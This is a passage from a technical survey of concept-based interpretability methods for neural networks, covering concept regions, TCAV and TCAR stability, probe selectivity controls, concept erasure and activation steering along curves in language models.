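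The medical example uses the records of 171,942 men with prostate cancer that had not spread to distant parts of the body. A network used each patient's age, a blood test, the tumour's stage and two Gleason scores, which rate how abnormal the tumour tissue looks, to predict whether he died of the cancer. The concepts were the five grades that doctors use to judge how likely the cancer is to spread. The grade wasn't an input, but it follows from the Gleason scores. For instance, a score of 3 followed by 4 gives grade 2, while 4 followed by 3 gives grade 3.

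The classifiers recognised the grades with 90–100% accuracy, using 250 positive and 250 negative examples. The TCAR scores linked higher grades with death, and the Gleason scores were the most important features in the input maps. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system.

This example used a linear kernel, so each region was everything on one side of a hyperplane, and the result provides no evidence about concepts with several clusters. It is also weak evidence that the network rediscovered the grade, because a layer that only passed on the two Gleason scores would contain everything needed to work out the grade, even if the network never grouped patients by grade.

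### A comparison on indoor and outdoor scenes

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared linear and kernel classifiers on a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as bathrooms, kitchens and streets. Both classifiers were support vector machines, so this comparison isolates the kernel's effect better than the original test did. The layer they analysed had 64 neurons, 14 of which were never active.

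The researchers mainly aimed to compare three ways of finding candidate concepts. The first uses formal logic to search a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories. The second is CLIP-Dissect, a tool that uses an image-and-text model to name neurons, and the third is the language model GPT-4. For each concept, the researchers collected up to 200 pictures from Google Images, added pictures without the concept, and held out a fifth of the total for testing.

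| Source of concepts | Number of concepts | Linear, mean accuracy | Kernel, mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia categories | 69 | 0.9154 | 0.9150 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 22 | 0.9160 | 0.9259 |
| GPT-4 | 21 | 0.8757 | 0.8887 |

On average, the kernel made no difference for the largest set and added about one percentage point for the other two. Among the CLIP-Dissect concepts, it was better for 12, worse for 6 and tied for 4. Among the GPT-4 concepts, it was better for 14, worse for 4 and tied for 3. The small advantage is therefore fairly consistent in these two sets, although they share some concepts, such as "bedroom" and "bathroom".

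Results for single concepts varied more. The kernel raised accuracy from 73% to 82% for "outdoor urban scene" and from 80% to 86% for "kitchen scene". It lowered accuracy from 91% to 85% for "municipal" and from 93% to 83% for "flusher". These differences are too noisy to show whether broad concepts with varied examples benefit more from a curved boundary. Many of the accuracies are multiples of 1/80, which suggests that a single test picture often changed accuracy by more than one percentage point.

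In a signed review of what appears to be a later journal submission of this work, Bergamin also notes that neither classifier is consistently better and asks for the width of the Gaussian kernel, which the manuscript didn't report. A very wide kernel behaves almost like a linear classifier, which could by itself explain a tie.

Bergamin also doubts that the researchers tuned the networks well enough. ResNet50V2 reached 86% accuracy on validation images, while the closely related ResNet50 reached 27%, and no other network exceeded 54%. The comparison covers only the one network that trained well, so it is unclear whether the result holds for other networks.

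### Regions and clusters in digit networks

Bíla and Farkaš's *In Search of Meaning* fitted regions at every layer of a three-layer digit network, using the same four concepts. Accuracy rose towards the output, as in the original study. The paper didn't fit linear classifiers, so it confirms the effect of depth but not the kernel's advantage over them.

Bíla and Farkaš also clustered the latent points without labels and fitted a region to each cluster. These classifiers were more accurate than those for the named concepts. This is expected because a clustering algorithm groups nearby points and a Gaussian kernel also works by distance. Concept smoothness requires concept boundaries to follow the gaps between clusters, and the lower accuracy for named concepts suggests that their boundaries don't always do so. They describe the results as a pilot and plan to study colour images next.

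### Drawing new negative examples

A user who collects 50 pictures of stripes usually keeps them all but draws the negative examples at random from a much larger pool. Wenkmann and Garreau studied how the results change when the user draws new negative examples.

The effect is easiest to calculate for the difference of means. The positive mean stays fixed, so only the mean of the N negative examples varies. The variance of an average of N independent values is the variance of one value divided by N. If one latent coordinate has a variance of 4 across random images, the corresponding entry of the CAV has a variance of 0.04 with 100 negative examples and 0.01 with 400. Wenkmann and Garreau prove that the variance also falls in proportion to 1/N for logistic regression and linear support vector classifiers, under technical conditions.

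The tests covered images, census records, text and models that combine images with text. For each N between 10 and 300, 50 vectors were fitted to different random samples of N examples, and the variances of the vectors' coordinates were added up. For a ResNet-50 and concepts such as "striped", the total for logistic regression was about 7.71/N + 0.10. Increasing N from 10 to 100 reduced it from 0.87 to 0.18, about a fivefold drop, whereas the theory predicts a tenfold drop for large N. The total for the difference of means fell almost ninefold, which is closer to the prediction.

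The variance of regions was measured in the same way as for CAVs, using the SVC's vector in the kernel's feature space. In the same layer, it was about 3.3/N + 0.02, where N is the number of negative examples, so regions also become more stable as N increases. Computing time grows with the square of N for regions, but in proportion to N for CAVs. In tests on the census network, stronger regularization also made CAVs more stable, while the random starting point of the fit made little difference.

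### Why stable vectors can give unstable scores

A TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so it can keep varying even when the CAV has almost stopped changing. Suppose the estimated sensitivity is normally distributed around its true value with a standard deviation of 1/√N. If the true value is 0.1, the estimate is positive 84% of the time with N = 100 and 99.9% of the time with N = 900. If the true value is 0, the estimate is positive half the time for any N. Because all the examples in a class share one CAV, their signs can flip together instead of cancelling out.

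How much TCAV scores vary by chance depends on the task. For the class "zebra" in ResNet-50, Wenkmann and Garreau's fitted curves for logistic regression imply that the scores would have a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.04 even with unlimited negative examples. For concepts such as "positive adjectives" in BERT, a language model, the standard deviation would be 0.08 to 0.15. At 0.15, a score could move from 0.5 to 0.65 by chance.

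In the census network described earlier, TCAR scores were much more stable than TCAV scores. Results on images were more mixed. In one ResNet-50 layer, TCAR was more stable only above about 115 negative examples. With N negative examples, the variance was about 0.193/N for TCAR and 0.040/N + 0.0013 for TCAV with logistic regression. This gives standard deviations of 0.08 for TCAR and 0.05 for TCAV at N = 30, and 0.03 and 0.04 at N = 300.

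TCAR also uses a hard cut-off, but if concept smoothness holds, few latent points lie near the boundary, so a slight shift in the region should move only a few examples into or out of it. TCAV lacks this protection when the network ignores a concept.

Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dividing the negative examples into several batches, fitting a CAV to each and averaging the TCAV scores. Averaging s independent scores divides the variance of a single score by s. Schnoor and colleagues object that smaller batches make each CAV noisier.

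In the example above, if the true sensitivity is 0.1, a single CAV fitted to 900 negative examples gives a positive sign 99.9% of the time. Nine CAVs with 100 examples each give a positive sign 84% of the time, and 36 CAVs with 25 examples each do so 69% of the time. Smaller batches pull the average towards 0.5, so scores from batches of different sizes aren't comparable.

Schnoor and colleagues instead fit one CAV to all the examples and replace the hard sign with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where S is the sensitivity, Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and α controls how sharply the function rises. With α = 10, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.54 and one of 0.3 as 0.999. Assuming normally distributed sensitivities, they find a value of α that gives the same mean as averaging over batches, with no more variance. With another value of α, each example contributes the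 probability that its true sensitivity is positive.

The smooth score seems better when the concept may have little influence, because it also uses the size of the sensitivity. Users who keep the standard score should report the number and size of their batches.

### When a kernel helps

Comparing the number of classes with the number of dimensions helps reconcile the accuracy results. If each class forms a tight cluster, a hyperplane can normally separate any group of classes from the rest when the layer has at least k − 1 dimensions for k classes.

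The last hidden layer of the digit network has only five dimensions for ten classes. Cover's formula shows that hyperplanes can separate 764 of the 1,024 possible groupings of ten points in five dimensions, or about 75%. The rest need a curved or broken boundary, even if the network classifies every digit correctly. The layer before it has ten dimensions, so a hyperplane could separate any grouping there. This fits the finding that the kernel helped most in the last layers. However, image classifiers normally have more dimensions than classes in their last hidden layer.

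The scene network has 50 active neurons for ten classes, which gives it plenty of dimensions for separating them. Many of its concepts are also objects typical of one kind of scene, such as a shower stall in a bathroom. A linear classifier already does well on these concepts, so a kernel adds little. The bird networks have 2,048 dimensions for 200 species, which is consistent with the small gap between the linear and kernel classifiers for ResNet-50 but doesn't explain the larger gap for Inception-v3. In Inception-v3, the species may have formed looser clusters, or the linear classifier may have been poorly fitted.

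Counting classes doesn't help with the four heartbeat concepts, because they all lie within the class "abnormal". The network is trained to separate normal beats from abnormal ones, but not to arrange the kinds of abnormal beat in any particular way. A kernel is likely to help more with concepts like these, provided the layer still contains the information that distinguishes them.

A large gain from a kernel doesn't prove that the concept has several clusters. A fusion beat occurs when a normal and a ventricular impulse coincide, so its latent point might lie between those of normal and ventricular beats. No hyperplane could then separate fusion beats from both other types, even if the fusion beats formed a single compact cluster. Crabbé and van der Schaar compare accuracies but don't count the clusters of positive examples, so their results can't show whether a gain comes from this arrangement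 or from several clusters, as with the striped animals.

One way to tell them apart would be to cluster the positive examples and fit a linear classifier to each cluster separately. This would work for the square of four animals, where a line can cut off either striped animal but not both. If the linear classifiers succeed for the separate clusters but fail for the whole concept, the concept needs several pieces. If they also fail for the separate clusters, the kernel's advantage comes at least partly from curved boundaries around single clusters.

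## Whether a concept region shows what the network uses

If a concept region can be used to identify stripes in new photographs, the layer's activations contain enough information to tell striped things from plain ones. This doesn't show that the network represents stripes as such, or that stripes affect its output. The pixels of a photograph also contain that information, and a flexible classifier fitted to raw pixels could build the concept itself, without any processing by the network.

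Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough examples can learn any task from them. This problem also applies to concept regions, because a Gaussian kernel can fit any labelling of distinct points.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang's remedy is to test each probe on a second, meaningless task. In their main example, probes predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly assign each distinct word one of 45 tags and use that tag wherever the word appears, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. Because these tags are unrelated to grammar, a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus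 the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large neural probe is slightly more accurate than the linear one, but it is also much better at memorising random tags, so its lead is weak evidence that ELMo stores parts of speech in a non-linear form.

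Low selectivity doesn't prove that a flexible probe is wrong, though. On the harder task of finding which word each word depends on grammatically, a neural probe tuned for selectivity reached 92.8%, compared with 91.0% for the simplest kind of probe. Hewitt and Liang conclude that simple probes miss some of the information about sentence structure. Simple probes could also miss some of the information about stripes.

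Selectivity also depends on the layer. For the linear probe it was 26.0 in ELMo's first layer and 31.4 in the second, probably because word identity is easier to read in the first. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. Its method, which probes a language model by prompting it, reached 74.5% on random tags. That result would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

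High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe merely recognises each word and looks up its label. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes further and treats high selectivity as a sign that the layer genuinely encodes the property. That is too strong, because the probe could also succeed by combining simpler features that the network never combines.

### What the usual tests leave open

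For concept regions, the equivalent shortcut is to recognise the class and look up its label. Held-out accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the shortcut works equally well on new photographs. The permutation test that Crabbé and van der Schaar ran doesn't rule it out either, because a classifier fitted to shuffled labels should score about 50% on new examples, and one fitted to any labels that follow the classes will beat that.

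In the digit test, the class determines every concept label. The same is true of the birds, because Crabbé and van der Schaar prepared those labels with the procedure from *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). The procedure takes a majority vote within each species, so if more than half of the crows have the label "black wings", every crow gets it. It then keeps only the attributes that apply to at least ten species, which reduces 312 attributes to 112.

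Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that a model can reach 100% concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up all its attributes, without using any other evidence from the picture.

### A control with random classes

If a layer separates the ten digits well, a made-up concept such as "digits 1, 4, 6 and 9" satisfies concept smoothness just as "loop" does, because few points lie between the clusters for these four digits and those for the other six. A region should capture the made-up concept about as easily as "loop", although nothing in the network's training singles out these four digits.

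Suppose a kernel classifier identifies the correct digit for 98% of new latent points. Looking up whether that digit belongs to the concept then gives the right answer at least 98% of the time, whichever digits the concept includes. If concept regions do as well as this lookup, a real concept can beat a made-up one by at most two percentage points.

A control for "loop", which covers five digits, could work as follows:

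1. Draw random groups of five digits from the 252 possible groups.
2. Fit a region to each group, using the same layer, kernel and number of examples as for "loop".
3. Measure each region's accuracy on held-out examples.
4. Subtract the average from the accuracy for "loop", and count how many random groups do at least as well.

This experiment is only proposed, so its outcome is a prediction. Real concepts would probably keep a small advantage over random groups even in the last hidden layer, because networks tend to confuse digits that look alike. Mistaking a 3 for a 5 doesn't lower the accuracy for "curvature", which includes both digits, but it does lower the accuracy for a random group that includes only one of them. The advantage should be larger in earlier layers, where similar shapes may lie close together before the network has separated the classes. If "loop" did no better than random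 groups in any layer, its high accuracy would show only that the network separates digits.

The control could also help explain why the kernel outperforms linear classifiers. Hyperplanes fail to separate about a quarter of the possible groupings of digits in the network's narrow last hidden layer, so part of the kernel's advantage may come from its ability to group any set of digits.

### Concepts that vary within a class

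Even if an arbitrary group would do as well, the region for "loop" correctly describes where the network puts looped digits, and users can rely on it to find them. But this doesn't support Crabbé and van der Schaar's further suggestion that the models learn the concepts as intended.

The objection largely doesn't apply to concepts that vary within a class, because recognising the class isn't enough to find them. The four kinds of abnormal heartbeat are an example, provided the negative examples are suitable. Suppose 80% of the negative examples for "fusion beat" are normal beats. A classifier that labels every abnormal beat as a fusion beat would correctly label all the positive examples and 80% of the negative ones, which is 90% accuracy on a balanced set. Drawing the negative examples only from other abnormal beats would remove this shortcut.

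The bird dataset also contains the original labels for individual photographs, which agree with the majority-vote labels on only about 82% of image–attribute pairs. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the disagreements to hidden body parts, labelling errors and real differences within a species, such as between males and females. They argue that a model scoring well above 82% on the majority-vote labels must be predicting attributes that are typical of the species but not visible in the picture. Concept regions reached 93%, but on balanced samples, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

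Saralajew and colleagues found a similar shortcut in networks that predict a bird's attributes and then use them to predict its species. When they restricted these networks to small image patches and trained them on majority-vote labels, the networks used the bird's head to predict attributes of its body, wings and tail.

A within-class control would shuffle the labels of individual photographs within each species. Suppose red wings are visible in 90% of the photographs of one species and 10% of the photographs of another. Recognising the species alone gives 90% accuracy on both the real and the shuffled labels. If a region scores 97% on the real labels, the extra seven points must come from something that varies within a species.

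*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses both kinds of control in a language model. Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from the model's written reasoning will recover an answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control, much like a random group of classes, gives all the states at a position the same random label. The other control shuffles the real labels within each position.

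The paper measures performance by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on labels shuffled within positions, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in the other. They must therefore detect something besides position.

### Dependence on the example set

What a region represents also depends on which examples the user picks. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) fitted CAVs for 32 concepts in a scene classifier, using two collections of labelled images. The vectors from both collections detected the concepts well, with average AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the two vectors for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.08. The researchers suspect that this is due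 to differences between the collections. For instance, dogs appear in 12% of the images in one and 0.5% in the other.

Two accurate vectors can be perpendicular even for a simple concept. Suppose that, in coordinates (u, v), the positive examples are near (1, 1) and the negative ones are near (−1, −1). The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly. If a class output is u − v, its sensitivity is 1 along the first vector and −1 along the second, so two users who chose different vectors could reach opposite conclusions about the concept's influence.

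Regions would avoid this problem, because a region fitted to either collection would include the cluster at (1, 1) and exclude the other cluster. But regions are vulnerable when a collection lacks some of the concept's clusters. If one collection shows stripes on animals and the other shows them on curtains, the two regions may barely overlap. Users can check for this by fitting a region to one collection and testing it on the other. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing examples that resemble the network's training data.

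They also found that concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. The median normalized average precision, a ranking score that adjusts for how common each label is, was 7.6% for everyday concepts and 37.5% for scene classes. For the birds, it was 2.3% for attributes and 65.9% for species. A network probably doesn't recognise bathrooms by their bathtubs if bathtubs are harder to learn than bathrooms. However, the concept classifiers were linear, so a concept with several clusters could seem harder to learn than it is.

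### Entangled concepts

A region or vector may also capture a second concept that tends to accompany the first. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call the vector w₁ for one concept entangled with a second concept if

w₁ · h⁺ > w₁ · h⁻

for every positive example h⁺ and every negative example h⁻ of the second concept. For example, a vector for "striped" might also give red things higher scores than other things. The TCAV score for stripes would then include the effect of redness, and a user couldn't separate the two.

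Nicolson and colleagues studied this with artificial images whose shapes, colours and textures they controlled. They also examined a network that diagnoses melanoma from pictures of skin, and found that entanglement made the explanations impossible to interpret. Changing the negative examples substantially changed what a CAV meant. Where the concept appears in the examples can also matter, since pictures with stripes on the left can produce a vector for "stripes on the left" rather than for stripes in general.

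The same definition applies to regions if we replace w₁ · h with the SVC's score. If the positive examples are all striped animals and the negative examples are random scenes, the region may cover animals in general. If the negative examples are spotted animals instead, the SVC has to separate stripes from spots, but its label for a plain wall would be close to arbitrary.

Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, reduce entanglement by fitting several CAVs together and minimizing

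CAV loss + α × (sum of the squared cosines between different CAVs).

The second term pushes the vectors towards right angles with each other. In photographs of celebrities, the CAVs for "beard" and "necktie" were similar because both are common in pictures of men. After the adjustment, the CAVs were nearly perpendicular and separated the examples almost as well as before. Adding the adjusted "necktie" vector in an image generator produced neckties without adding correlated features such as moustaches. Removing a concept also affected correlated concepts less than before.

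However, the right angles come from the loss, so they are not evidence that the network represents the concepts separately. If α is too large, training is likely to produce random perpendicular vectors unrelated to the concepts. Regions have no angle to adjust, so balancing the examples would be simpler, for instance by making neckties equally common among bearded and beardless faces.

### Erasing a concept

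Even a perfectly disentangled region shows only what a layer contains, not whether the network uses it. TCAR ignores the output layer, and Concept Gradient measures only the effect of small changes. A stronger test is to change the activations substantially and check whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

One such intervention is to erase the concept. Linear erasure removes directions from latent space until a linear classifier can no longer predict the concept. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applied it to gender in word representations, and kernel classifiers trained on the result still recovered gender with over 99% accuracy.

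The four animals at the corners of a square are an extreme case. Logistic regression on their two coordinates can't improve on a constant prediction for "stripes", so linear erasure would remove nothing. A kernel classifier could still recognise every striped animal.

Ravfogel and colleagues therefore erase the concept in a kernel's feature space. In the map from the kernel trick example, Φ(u, v) = (u², √2·uv, v²), the middle coordinate separates the striped animals from the others. Setting that coordinate to zero puts all four animals at (1, 0, 1), so a classifier using this kernel can no longer separate them.

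But the rest of the network takes a latent point as input, and no latent point has these features, because uv can't be 0 when u² and v² are both 1. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a small network to produce latent points whose features are as close as possible to the erased ones.

By their criterion, the best substitutes in this example are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), the midpoints of the square's sides. A tiger might move to (1, 0), halfway to the lion, or to (−1, 0), halfway between the zebra and the cow. The second move would also remove the information that the tiger is a big cat. If the network then stopped recognising the tiger, the loss of its stripes might not be the reason.

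Erasing a concept for one kernel also doesn't erase it for others. In the experiments, the method protected against classifiers with the same kernel, but those with different kernels could still recover gender. In one dimension, for example, suppose half the positive examples are at h = −1 and half at h = 1, while half the negative examples are at h = 0 and a quarter each are at h = −√2 and h = √2. In both groups, h averages 0 and h² averages 1, so a least-squares predictor that uses only h and h² can't separate them. But the groups share no positions, so a narrow Gaussian kernel separates them perfectly.

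If the network's output stays the same after an erasure, the network may not use the concept, or its later layers may still use information about the concept that erasure with the chosen kernel did not remove. Ravfogel and colleagues left complete non-linear erasure as an open problem.

### Steering with subspaces and curves

Another intervention moves the activation towards a concept, as in the MAXBENCH comparison of shapes. There, Appapogu and colleagues replace a language model's activation h with

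h′ = (1 − α)h + αs,

where s is a point sampled from the fitted shape and α is the strength of the intervention. Another language model grades the resulting text from 0 to 2 on whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the prompt. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures variety, so a method that always produces cats for "animals" does badly. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any one of them is low.

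These are some of the results for Gemma-3-1B, averaged over the concepts:

| Method | Concept | Variety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one direction | 0.63 | 1.42 | 1.04 |
| Sparse autoencoder directions | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.99 |
| One region from a mixture of factor analysers | 1.37 | 1.44 | 1.40 |
| Random points around the concept's mean | 1.12 | 1.53 | 1.39 |
| Flat subspace through the concept's mean | 1.64 | 1.53 | 1.59 |
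| Prompting | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The flat subspace in this table uses the differences between the means of individual values, such as "lion" and "sparrow". Text produced with it mainly improves on text produced with a single direction by expressing the concept more reliably, and the two differ little in variety. The subspace also produced more instances of animals absent from the fitting data, 72 compared with 41.

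Random points around the mean did much worse in the other three models, so a concept's location isn't always enough. Prompting did poorly in this small model but was generally the best method in larger ones.

Appapogu and colleagues also fitted curves to the days of the week. The overall scores were:

| Model | Curve through all seven days | Curve with some days missing | Best flat subspace | Prompting |
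|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.81 | 1.86 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.73 | 1.64 | 1.72 | 1.80 |

Some days were also missing for the flat subspaces, so the second column gives the fairer comparison. In that column, the curve tied with the best subspace in one model and did worse in the other two. The benchmark didn't include kernel regions. The mixture method used only the region that best matched each concept, so it would miss the other clusters of a scattered concept.

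### Moving along a curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, make a stronger case for curves by comparing whole paths. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. They fitted one curve through the average activations for each answer in layer 28 and another through the average output probabilities.

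Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.999 for people's ages. Straight-line distances between activations gave lower correlations of 0.89 and 0.36, respectively.

They then moved the activation from one value to another in 50 steps. Along the curve, the model's prediction passed through the intermediate days in order. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is 0.22 times the radius from the centre, which is far from every day.

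Gupta and colleagues, who found seven separate weekday clusters in early layers, give reasons to be cautious about the smooth transitions. The arithmetic questions strongly push the model to answer with a weekday, and the seven days took up 74% of the next-word probability in those questions, compared with 2% in Gupta and colleagues' own sentences. In nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday, the latent points again formed seven clusters with almost nothing between them. Changing the context shifted all seven clusters together but didn't rotate them around the circle. A smooth change in the output therefore doesn't show that the model normally uses the points between the clusters.

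The path also matters less if the goal is only to reach another day, because each step along it is a separate run of the model. If we replace Monday's activation with Thursday's directly, the model never processes the activations in between. The path matters when we stop partway, as in MAXBENCH when α is below 1.

### Choosing a cluster and a path

An intervention on a concept with several clusters has to specify which cluster to move to. Suppose we want to add stripes to the lion at (1, −1). The tiger at (1, 1) and the zebra at (−1, −1) are both at distance 2 from it. Moving to the tiger keeps the animal a big cat but changes the background, while moving to the zebra keeps the background but turns the lion into a hoofed animal. "Add stripes" doesn't determine the choice, so the user also has to decide what should stay the same.

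Following the concept density uphill doesn't solve this problem. With γ = 0.5, the gradient at the lion is (−0.117, 0.117), which points to the origin, the centre of the square. By symmetry, the path leads to the origin and stops there because the gradient is zero. The origin is equally far from all four animals and belongs to none of their clusters. With real data, small irregularities would turn the path towards the tiger or the zebra.

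A straight path from the lion to the tiger crosses the region's boundary at (1, 0), halfway between the two clusters. If concept smoothness holds, every path into the region crosses such a gap, where latent points are rare. Leaving an activation in the gap could produce odd behaviour that reveals little about stripes. Researchers should therefore report how far they move the activation as well as where, and also test an equally long move in an unrelated direction, as Gupta and colleagues did when they tested whether the weekday circle encodes the time of day.

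Moving a lion's representation into the tiger cluster changes everything that distinguishes the two species, so a change in output from "lion" to "tiger" shows only that the network can tell them apart, not that it uses stripes. A move into one of the clusters of "digits 1, 4, 6 and 9" would change the predicted digit in the same way. A convincing test would measure a behaviour that depends on what the clusters have in common.

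Researchers could run such a test on "weekend", which covers the clusters for Saturday and Sunday. In the prompt "It is Wednesday, so the bank is", moving Wednesday's activation to either cluster should make "closed" more likely, while moving it to the cluster for Tuesday or Friday should not. If only the move to Sunday has this effect, the model is responding to Sunday rather than to weekends in general. If both moves have it, the model may still have learned a separate fact about each day, and researchers would have to check whether the two moves produce the same change in later layers.
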